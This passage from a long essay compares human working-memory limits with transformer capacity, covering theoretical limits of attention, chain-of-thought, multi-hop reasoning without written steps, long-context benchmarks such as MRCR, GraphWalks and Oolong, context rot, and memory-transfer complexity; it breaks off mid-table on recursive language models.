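*Why is capacity limited?* (1998), a commentary on the original paper, raises doubts about how representative the evidence was and about the distinction between parallel and serial processing. If people process a proportion in two quick steps, four is not the number of variables they can relate at once. The limit applies only to deliberate reasoning about relations. People recognize a face from far more than four features, but they use specialized processes that don't require reasoning about how the features fit together.

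### What a chunk hides

People might get around the limit by packing several variables into one chunk. Speed, for example, combines distance and time. Comparing the distances and times of two cars involves four variables, while comparing their speeds involves only two. But to work out how the comparison would change if one car had taken a longer route in the same time, people have to split speed back into distance and time.

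According to Halford and colleagues, people can't examine the relations inside a chunk while treating it as a single unit. SF would have had this difficulty if Chase and Ericsson had asked him whether the third digit of one running time was larger than the third digit of the next. Chunking therefore helps when a question is about the chunks as wholes, and experts' chunks usually suit the questions that come up in their field. It helps much less with an unfamiliar problem in which any detail might affect any other.

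People can also divide a problem into steps. Someone with a pencil and the 32 tomato yields can work out the five-way interaction with 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. But they need to know which subtractions to make, and they may have little sense of what the final number means.

### Cheap pairs and expensive triples

Four items form six pairs and four triples. A million tokens form about 500 billion pairs and 167 quadrillion triples. A computer checking a trillion combinations per second would take half a second for the pairs and about two days for the triples.

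Standard attention computes a score for each pair of tokens but not for triples. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) prove in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* that this makes a large difference in a single layer. In their pair-matching task, the model must determine, for each number in a list, whether adding another number from the list gives a multiple of 100. In the list 12, 37, 63, 51, the number 37 has a match because 37 + 63 = 100, but 12 has none. In the triple-matching task, the model looks for two other numbers to add, and 12 has a match because 12 + 37 + 51 = 100.

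One attention head can match pairs in a list of any length. It treats each number as an angle, with 100 as a full turn, and computes the score

$$s(x_i, x_j) = c \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

where $M$ is 100 in this example and $c$ is a large constant. The score is highest when the two numbers add up to a multiple of $M$, so a number that has a match gives it almost all of its attention. An extra blank token receives the attention if there is no match. The head needs keys of only three numbers each, with enough precision to tell the possible values apart.

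This method fails for triples. Whether 37 is useful to 12 depends on whether the list also contains 51, but the layer computes the score from 12 and 37 alone. Sanford and colleagues prove that, for long enough lists, one layer can't match triples correctly in every case if

$$mpH \le \frac{\kappa N}{\log \log N}$$

where $N$ is the length of the list, $m$ is the length of a key, $p$ is the number of bits in each number the layer uses, $H$ is the number of heads, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The layer therefore has to grow almost as fast as the list. In Llama 1 65B, $mpH$ is about 131,000, but the theorem doesn't give a value for $\kappa$, so it can't tell us at what length a layer of that size would fail.

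The theorem assumes standard attention and a range of possible values larger than $N$. It holds even if the transformer can do unlimited computation on each token separately. But it covers only one layer, and Llama has 80. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that deeper transformers can't match triples efficiently either. They give a heuristic argument for this but no proof, and two layers are enough for the restricted lists they use to prove the one-layer result.

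They also suspect that pure triple problems are rare in language. A subject, verb and object are usually close together, and a model can link two of them before adding the third. One layer can match triples if all three numbers are within a short stretch of the list, and two layers can match them if two of the numbers are neighbors.

Another of their results is more favorable to Bostrom. If a token specifies the relevant positions, one head can collect the values from all of them, provided its keys are long enough for the number of values. The small network in the layer can then compute any relation among those values. So in principle a transformer can relate five variables in known places without special difficulty, while people can only guess at a five-way interaction. Trained models often do worse than this, as the tests of binding showed. Transformers have more trouble searching a long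 text for combinations that nothing marks in advance.

### Joining two facts

Many questions require a reader to look up one fact and use it to look up another. Suppose a company directory contains thousands of sentences like "John's manager is Helen" and "Helen's office is 4127", and someone asks for the office of John's manager. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, call this function composition, because it applies one function (a person's office) to the result of another (a person's manager).

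They imagine three people working together. Grace has the list of managers, Faye has the list of offices, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen", the name of John's manager. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send the whole list of offices. With $n$ people and $n$ possible offices, that list takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.

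A single transformer layer is in Xavier's position. At the token "John", it receives information about the offices only through its heads, and each head delivers a weighted average of fixed size. If the layer has $H$ heads, each with vectors of $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, it can't answer reliably when

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

For a layer the size of those in Llama 1 65B, with 16-bit numbers, the left side is about 132,000, and the right side exceeds it above about 10,000 people. With 20,000 people, Peng and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of at least 18%. That rate is an average over random directories, since a company with everyone in the same office would need a much shorter message.

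A second layer can get around this limit. The first layer brings "Helen" to the token "John", and the second looks up Helen's office. But longer chains need more layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument from one layer to any fixed number, using a task whose chain of functions gets longer as layers are added.

Peng and colleagues also use a different argument to prove limits for transformers with many layers. One problem they consider is whether a series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal, as in a logical proof or a journey with connecting flights. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every case of this problem in a single pass, assuming L ≠ NL, a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory. The result doesn't establish how large a problem must be before the model fails, and Peng and colleagues describe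 such results as "mere warnings".

### Questions about a whole text

In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) offer a way to predict which questions about a long text should be hard. They cut the text in two at an arbitrary point and give the model the whole second part, but only a short summary and a few individual tokens from the first. The model has to prepare the summary without knowing what comes later, since a transformer can't look ahead, but it can choose the tokens after reading the second part. A question is easy if the summary length and the number of tokens needed to answer it stay fixed as the text gets longer, wherever the cut falls.

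By this standard, checking whether two long lists are identical is easy. If the cut falls between them, the model only has to find one entry in the first list that differs from its counterpart in the second. Determining whether most of a hotel's reviews are positive is hard, because no single review can show it and the summary has to contain a count. The size of that count grows with the number of reviews, from 10 bits for a thousand to 20 for a million. Finding out whether a list of flights connects two cities is harder still, because the information needed grows as a power of the number of flights. Matching triples is also hard.

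Schnabel and colleagues call this model a bounded attention prefix oracle. It allows unlimited computation on both sides of the cut and perfect knowledge of every token's position. In one way it is stricter than a real transformer, because it can select only original tokens, not the results of earlier layers. Schnabel and colleagues prove that counting a majority, finding a route and matching triples stay hard in a version with several layers of attention.

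Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that answered without written reasoning, because the mathematics doesn't show that real models have a small, fixed bandwidth. They gave each model 100 examples of every problem at each length. Most models did well on the easy problems at every length, but none did better than guessing on the hard ones once the input had 200 entries. The models were also far more accurate at finding one negative hotel review among many positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive.

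The failure at counting is surprising because 20 bits is only about a millionth of the 2.5 megabytes that Llama 1 65B caches for every token. The architecture has plenty of room for a count, but the models didn't use it well. Schnabel and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that low bandwidth may help a model generalize, which resembles the argument that a small working memory helps people.

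### What written steps add, and what they cost

Chain of thought removes most of these limits. Once the model has written "John's manager is Helen", finding the office takes a single lookup. To judge the hotel reviews, it can write a running total after each one.

How much this adds depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that

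$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the input and $t(n)$ is the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. The left side means that a transformer can do anything in $t(n)$ written steps that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can do in $t(n)$ steps of its own. The right side means that it can't solve problems that require more memory than about $t(n) + \log n$.

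| Growth of the written steps | For 1,000 tokens of input | For a million tokens | What the steps make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 10 | About 20 | No known practical gain |
| Linear | 1,000 | 1 million | Following any fixed set of rules that updates one of a limited number of states |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 1 trillion | Finding out whether a route exists in any network of one-way links |

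These numbers leave out constant factors. Transformers that write no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can also solve. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results still place such transformers in TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For the left side of the formula, they also assume two small changes to the standard architecture and an idealized form of attention that gives equal weight to every token it selects. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. The claim that transformers can't do the same things without writing also depends on standard conjectures about computation.

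At 100 tokens per second, a trillion steps would take more than 300 years. That figure comes from a general method that works for every network, and a model can often do better. If it guesses a good route, it only has to write the stops along the way. It can also write a program and have a computer run the search.

Schnabel and colleagues similarly found that, with chain of thought, a two-bit summary and a choice of three tokens are enough for any problem a computer can solve. But their method writes out the simulated computer's entire memory at every step. In their experiments, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the hard problems very well when they could reason at length, often using thousands of tokens and sometimes more than 10,000. The other models were limited to about 250 words, and writing out their reasoning helped them only modestly.

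Peng and colleagues also prove that long chains of lookups require a minimum number of written steps, proportional to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. The proof covers only a single layer, and for a layer the size of Llama's, the square root is below 3 even with a million people in the directory, so the result has little bearing on today's models.

### How many steps models take without writing

The theorems don't establish how much a trained model can do before it writes anything. Researchers usually measure this by having the model answer questions that require several lookups, or hops, without writing out its reasoning. "In which office is John's manager?" requires two hops.

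Two hops were already difficult for the models of 2024. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on invented facts, so they couldn't have memorized the answers. Without writing out the steps, the models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not with another invented fact. Small models still struggle. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models almost always gave the right birth year when it took one hop, but most were close to guessing when it took two. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

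The leading models have moved well beyond this. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that had to be answered with a single word. One asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it:

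| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. These estimates come from 24 invented questions, not a systematic test, and a model may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. But Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, since the questions were invented, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning.

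Ward, Gould and Woodruff compared models with people in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave models 43 sets of tasks to do without a chain of thought, then estimated the task length, measured by how long people took, at which each model succeeded half the time. For GPT-5.5, this length was about three minutes. It had doubled roughly every year across models released since 2019, and Ward and colleagues projected that it would reach about seven minutes by 2028.

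Astra seems to have passed that mark. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes using only mathematics, according to a summary of the same estimate. The range is wide because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes, and one reader objected that Astra might well succeed at some of them. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, the estimate is only one or two minutes, with or without the imaginary tasks.

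The separate scores are more informative than the average. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where GPT-5.5 got 63% right, but Astra scored only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, another number puzzle. In these puzzles many constraints apply at once, and people normally solve them with a pencil, one square at a time.

Adding meaningless text also helped on some tasks. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem, Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers gave the model more tokens at which to compute, so a longer context can improve a model's reasoning even when it contains no extra information about the problem.

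The number of steps a model can take without writing them down depends on its training as well as its number of layers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes earlier work in which even small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. When models trained on problems of one fixed depth and got credit only if every step was right, they learned to plan far fewer steps ahead. Better training could therefore increase the number of steps without changing the architecture.

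A model may also fail because it works out the airport's namesake only in its upper layers, after the layers that could supply the next fact have already run. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that many failures on two-hop questions come from finding the first answer too late, and that researchers could correct some of them by rerunning part of the computation.

A looped transformer does this routinely, by passing each token through the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects that looping explains Astra's improvement, while OpenAI attributes it to the model's greater general intelligence. When the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka examined the question in September 2026, his description of Astra's design still relied partly on rumors. In theory, a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, according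 to a proof cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). But Astra's layers apparently allow less than twice as many consecutive steps as GPT-4's, while a written chain of thought can have many thousands.

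## How well current models reason over very long inputs

The questions in those tests of multi-step lookup are only a line or two long. With a long document, a model also has to find the relevant facts among hundreds of thousands of tokens before it can combine them. The leading models have become very good at finding facts but are still weaker at combining them, and Patel's claim about code bases depends on their ability to combine them.

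### From one planted sentence to a whole text

The simplest test is the "needle in a haystack". A researcher inserts a sentence such as "The code for the cellar door is 5518" into a long text and asks the model for the code. In December 2023, Claude 2.1 scored only 27% on Anthropic's version of this test. According to Willison, Anthropic raised the score to 98% by starting the model's answer with a phrase about the most relevant sentence in the context. The model could evidently find the sentence, but usually didn't without that phrase.

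In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about how strongly various drugs inhibit various proteins. Some were almost identical, such as the figures for one drug and two related proteins. The model correctly answered every question about a single fact, even when the facts filled 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. It answered only 31.6% of questions correctly when they required combining several facts.

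A model can often find a planted fact by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that shortcut. The text might say "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts but 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Subramani's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can make much longer chains of such inferences, at least in short questions.

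In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times. There might be eight requests for a poem about penguins, scattered among hundreds of others, and the model has to reproduce the sixth poem. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2* page calls this a reasoning task, but the reasoning involved is mostly counting. The main difficulty is telling similar items apart, as in the tests with overwritten values.

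GraphWalks comes closer to reasoning. The model reads a very long list of one-way links between random codes, such as "4f1 → c09", and has to list every code that is, say, three links away from a starting point. Each step depends on the one before, and the next link can be anywhere in the list. The usual score, called F1, penalizes both missing and wrong entries:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of codes in the right answer, $m$ is the number the model lists, and $c$ is the number it gets right. If the right answer has 20 codes and a model lists 18, 16 of them correct, it scores 84%. An easier version, called Parents, asks only for the codes that link directly to a given one.

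Other questions depend on the whole text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks like reading thousands of text messages and saying how many are spam. The model has to judge each message before it can count the spam, because no single message contains the answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on Oolong when the input was 128,000 tokens long. Schnabel and colleagues found the same weakness with hotel reviews.

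Two further tests use real documents. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. In one type of question, the model has to put events from a long novel in chronological order. AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions, each on about 100,000 tokens of material such as company reports. For example, the model might have to work out which of several firms raised its prices in the same year that its sales fell. These tests are the most realistic, but when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether it missed a passage, misread it or lacked background knowledge.

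### "Context rot"

In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the AI coding tool aider, complained that every model seemed to get confused when given more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Models stopped following their instructions and copied code incorrectly. That June, a Hacker News user coined the phrase "context rot" for a similar problem, which they had noticed at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5, and sooner in conversations full of distractions and dead ends. Willison quotes both Gauthier and the Hacker News user.

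"Context Rot" (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a study for the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks whose difficulty stayed the same while the input got longer. In one experiment, the models answered questions about a user's past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. They did much better with the short version, although the full history contained the same information.

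Other experiments in *Context Rot* varied the text around a planted fact. Some added distractors, such as writing advice from a professor when the question was about similar advice from a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Accuracy also fell faster with input length when the question's wording was less similar to the planted sentence. Surprisingly, models found the sentence more easily when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences into nonsense than when the text was a coherent essay.

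Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages for AI models, so it benefits if people believe long contexts work badly. Its experiments also don't establish whether length itself made the models perform worse or the models just failed to find the right passage.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer inputs hurt performance even when models can retrieve the information they need. They gave five models mathematics, question-answering and programming problems, and lengthened the input with irrelevant text. Even when the models could repeat all the relevant information exactly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, well within the lengths they were supposed to handle.

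Du and colleagues then ruled out several possible explanations. They replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which should cause little distraction, and performance still fell. It fell similarly when they put all the evidence directly before the question. It fell even when they blocked attention to the irrelevant tokens, so that the model could use only the relevant ones. These results suggest that a longer input can hurt a model's performance even when the model can recite the relevant text perfectly.

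They also found a partial remedy, which is to have the model write out the relevant evidence first and then solve the problem from that shorter text. This improved GPT-4o's results on one set of long-context tests by up to 4%, a modest gain, though GPT-4o was already good at those tests. Reasoning models now often copy out the passages they need without being told to, which may be one reason they handle long inputs better.

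### Why length might hurt

Early studies attributed much of models' difficulty with long inputs to the position of the relevant information. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5 answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle, compared with 56% when it was given no documents.

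Zahn and Chana found no such dip with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that their drug facts were easier because each question had one clearly identified answer, whereas Liu and colleagues used ordinary passages that could be more or less relevant. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also had models look up random codes in a list, and some did worst when the code was in the middle. The models of 2023 were probably worse at using the middle of a long text.

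Competition for attention is another possible cause. Suppose the score of one relevant token exceeds the score of each of $N$ irrelevant tokens by $\Delta$. Its share of the attention is then

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N}$$

With $\Delta = 10$, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention among a thousand irrelevant tokens, but only 2% among a million. To keep its 96% share among a million, $\Delta$ would have to grow by about 7. A good distractor does more harm than ordinary text because its score is close to the relevant token's. A single distractor token with the same score gets as much attention as the relevant token, however short the text is.

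But competition for attention can't explain the last experiment by Du and colleagues, because the irrelevant tokens were blocked and received no attention. They still affected the positions of the relevant tokens. Transformers use information about the distance between tokens, so a model trained mostly on shorter distances may handle a problem poorly when it is 30,000 tokens away from the instructions.

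Long distances between tokens are scarce in training. In a text of $L$ tokens, the share of token pairs at least $xL$ apart is about $(1-x)^2$. Even if every training text filled a million-token window, only a quarter of the pairs would be more than 500,000 tokens apart, and only 1% more than 900,000. Most real texts are far shorter, so the true shares are much lower. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that open models typically used no more than half of the length they had trained on, and proposed this scarcity as the explanation. When they made the models treat long distances as shorter, more familiar ones, the scores of two large models rose by more than 10 points without further training.

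If they are right, developers can reduce the problem by training on longer texts, and some now do. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that the company trained directly on sequences of several million tokens. Scarce training may also explain the weakness in reasoning better than it explains the weakness in search. It is easy to plant a fact in a long text and train a model to find it, but an expert needs many hours to write a question that depends on all of a 300-page report.

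Models can fail to notice what is missing from a text, and this weakness may come from attention itself. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to identify the missing lines. According to scores reproduced by Willison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 96% with sequences of numbers and 73% with poems, but only 40% with changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can attend to something in the text but has nothing to attend to when something is absent. Comparing entries in the same position doesn't work either, because a missing line moves every later line up one place. This makes the task harder than checking that two lists are identical, which should be easy by the standard of Schnabel and colleagues. An ordinary program for comparing documents would be a better way to check a contract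 for a deleted clause.

### How much of the decline has gone

On MRCR with eight similar requests, the scores near a million tokens changed enormously during 2026:

| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | September 2026 |

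The March scores come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the September scores from OpenAI. The three OpenAI models had inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, and the other two had a million. Aigazine gives a slightly higher score of 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and about 18.5% for earlier Claude models.

Astra's score also fell less than GPT-5.6 Sol's as inputs got longer. From inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens to the next range up, Sol's score dropped from 91.5% to 73.8%, and Astra's from 100% to 96.3%. Willison thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the same context window and probably does about as well.

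For finding the right item among similar ones, that seems a fair judgment. GraphWalks gives a less complete victory. Agentpedia reports these F1 scores from a system card that Anthropic published in June 2026:

| Model | Following links, 256,000 tokens | Following links, 1 million | Direct links only, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 83.3% |

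With a million tokens of input, Mythos 5 was nearly perfect when it only had to find direct links, but scored 18 points lower when it had to follow chains of links. This is probably the cleanest measure of the gap between search and reasoning, because both tasks use texts of the same kind and length. Part of the gap may come from errors accumulating over several searches. Very roughly, if following the links takes nine searches, each with a 97.5% chance of success, all nine will succeed about 80% of the time.

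Mythos 5, the newer model, also did better than Opus 4.8 at both lengths, but longer inputs seem to hurt the two about equally in proportion. From 256,000 tokens to a million, the shortfall from a perfect score grew by a factor of about 2.3 for both models, from 8.9 to 20.6 points for Mythos 5 and from 14.1 to 31.9 for Opus 4.8.

Results at shorter lengths can hide this problem. For following links in texts below 128,000 tokens, AI Stats lists scores of 93% for GPT-5.4 and 94% for GPT-5.2. Above that length, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* page lists only 45.4% for the newer GPT-5.5, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Long Context Benchmarks* describes a similar case on MRCR. GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect, but its results stopped at 256,000 tokens, and the decline became visible only in GPT-5.4's results, which covered longer inputs.

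Mythos 5, an older model, is the nearest guide to how well Claude Fable 5.2 reasons over long inputs. Anthropic has since changed its tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench. Fable 5.2 ranks first on the current index from Artificial Analysis, but AA-LCR is not among that index's nine tests. Anthropic described Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, but it was describing its own product, and the model was also using its own notes.

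Gemini 3 Pro is a generation older than Gemini 4, so its 24.5% is weak evidence about Google's current models. The gap between that score and the same model's 89.7% in Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR* does show how much depends on length, though that table, from January 2026, doesn't give the length of the inputs. Two open-weight models in the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 Thinking, scored 55.5% and 44.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released much stronger models, so their scores here are probably out of date.

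Most of these scores come from the companies that made the models, and each company chooses which tests and input lengths to publish. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduced a Stanford leaderboard to give independent and comparable results. Its five tasks include MRCR, multiple-choice questions about long texts, summaries of long texts, and questions that require one or several facts.

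### A window of four million tokens

SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released on December 2, 2026, has a context window four times as long as those of the leading models. Subquadratic says its attention method picks out relevant tokens from anywhere in the text, using computation that grows in proportion to length rather than with its square. The company reports a score of 92.6% on RULER with 4 million tokens. Most of RULER's 13 artificial tasks involve finding planted facts, and a few require tracing a chain of references or finding the most common words. Because the score is an average, a model could get 92.6% by doing twelve tasks perfectly and almost completely failing the thirteenth.

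Savant's results on real documents are harder to interpret as evidence about very long inputs. It scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, against 84.2% for GPT-6 Luna, 82.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 72.3% for Gemini Hydrogen. The test has only 100 questions, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens, a fortieth of Savant's window. Savant also scored 68% on LongBench v2, which includes some much longer texts, but Subquadratic gives no separate score for those texts and no scores for rival models.

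If independent testers confirm the RULER result, Savant will have extended reliable search to about 3 million words. They would need to run a test like GraphWalks or Oolong at the same length to find out whether it can also reason over that much text.

### Fifteen minutes for a novel

Human experts got 53.7% of LongBench v2's questions right when they had 15 minutes for each, and guessing would give 25%. When the test came out at the end of 2024, the best model that answered directly got 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned first, got 57.7%. Savant's 68% is well above the experts' score.

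The time limit makes this a narrow comparison. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, less than half the shortest text in the test. The experts could search within the documents, so the baseline measures how well people can search a text they don't have time to read. Reading 100,000 words would take them almost seven hours. With that much time they would surely do better, and might outperform Savant.

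The tests also differ in how much advantage a model has over a person with ordinary software. A person can find a planted sentence with a search function if they know which words to look for. A short program can follow the links in GraphWalks without error, so a programmer with a laptop would outscore Mythos 5 at a million tokens. Search is much less useful in NoLiMa, where a person would have to think of every building that might place a character in Dresden.

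Oolong is the most interesting case because someone has to classify each message before a program can count them. A text of 128,000 tokens might contain 4,000 short messages. At five seconds each, a person could sort them into spam and genuine messages in about five and a half hours, keeping a tally on paper. They would be hundreds of times slower than 2025 models, but would probably get much closer to the correct count.

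## Whether notes and search can replace a large context window

Katja Grace objected to Bostrom that a sheet of paper gives people much of what a larger working memory would. Someone who counts spam with a tally on paper, for example, has to keep only the current message in mind. How well this works depends on how often they have to check the paper and how long each check takes. Computers have the same problem, because a processor's fast memory is small and most data has to be kept in a larger, slower one. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent's context window to main memory and its outside stores to a disk.

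### Counting trips between two memories

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, worked out how many transfers between fast and slow memory some common calculations need. In their model, a computer can combine numbers only while they are in fast memory, which has room for $M$ of them. Slow memory is unlimited. They count only the numbers moved between the two, not the arithmetic.

To multiply two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the computer combines every row of the first table with every column of the second, so it needs each number $n$ times. Hong and Kung prove that the ordinary method takes at least

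$$Q = c\,\frac{n^3}{\sqrt{M}}$$

trips, where $c$ is a constant. The square root comes from the best way of doing the work, which is to divide the tables into square blocks. A fast memory four times as large holds blocks twice as wide. The computer can then use each number twice as often before replacing it, and makes half as many trips.

If $M$ grows from 4 to a million, the number of trips falls by a factor of $\sqrt{250{,}000}$, or 500. This ratio is convenient for arithmetic but meaningless as a comparison of minds. Ignoring the constant factor, someone who multiplied tables with 1,000 rows and made one trip every two seconds would spend about 32 years on trips with the small memory and 23 days with the large one.

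Sorting gains much less. Aggarwal and Vitter (1988), in *The Input/Output Complexity of Sorting and Related Problems*, show that if records move one at a time, sorting $N$ of them takes about

$$Q = c\,N\,\frac{\log(1+N)}{\log(1+M)}$$

trips. Raising $M$ from 4 to a million now saves a factor of less than nine. This is why a teacher with a small desk can put a thousand exam papers in order without much trouble, by sorting small piles and merging them.

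Other tasks gain little until fast memory can hold nearly everything. Hong and Kung's example is a grid of calculations, which could represent 1,000 account balances that a computer updates in rotation. Each new balance depends on the old one and on the balance the computer has just updated. The computer fetches each balance only once if fast memory has room for all of them, but if it has room for only 100, the computer has to fetch about 900 again in every round. After 1,000 rounds, that adds up to roughly 900 times as many fetches.

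### Doing without most of the paper

A computer can also do long calculations with surprisingly little memory of any kind. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any calculation a multitape Turing machine (one that reads and writes on several tapes) can finish in $t$ steps needs memory of only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$. Leaving out constants, a calculation of a trillion steps would need about 6 million cells of memory. The best earlier general method, from the 1970s, would need about 25 billion.

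The method divides the calculation into stretches, each of which depends on the results of a few earlier ones. The machine recomputes those results whenever it needs them, reusing the same memory, instead of storing them. This can take far longer than the original calculation. For a calculation of $t$ steps, a later version, in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026), takes time that grows exponentially with slightly more than $\sqrt{t}$. If $t$ is a trillion, $\sqrt{t}$ is a million, and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ has about 300,000 digits. Williams also doesn't know how to extend the proof to computers that can jump to any place in memory, which is closer to what attention does.

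These results are about models of computation, not minds. A number in fast memory isn't the same as a chunk in human working memory, and the proofs don't cover tiredness, copying errors or whether anyone understands the result. But they do help assess Deutsch's argument that people are universal. As he would expect, a small workspace doesn't rule out any of these calculations, though it can make them much slower. The slowdown ranges from less than ninefold for sorting to 500-fold for multiplying tables, and a person who also gave up most of the paper might never finish.

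### Letting a model search its input

A model with a small context can divide a problem among copies of itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a model that pauses, gives a subtask to a copy with a fresh context, and gets back only the answer. The paused contexts stay in outside storage. Yang and colleagues prove that with a context of length $S$, such a model can do calculations whose length is exponential in $S$. A model that works in a single context and summarizes as it goes can solve only problems that need memory of about $S$.

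They also trained three small models to evaluate positions in a tiny version of the board game Go, then tested them on longer searches than those in the training data. The recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1% for a model that wrote one long chain of thought and 5.6% for one that could erase its working and keep summaries. But even with recursion, if a step depends on a long text, some copy of the model still has to read that text or have a way to find the relevant part.

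Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply the idea to long inputs. Their system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model little more than how long it is and how it begins. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up, and send pieces to other copies or to a smaller model. The code collects the answers, so the main model never has to read the whole input. They compared this with GPT-5 reading the input directly, and with a system that summarized the input whenever the context filled up:

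| Task | Input length in tokens | Direct reading | Summaries | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
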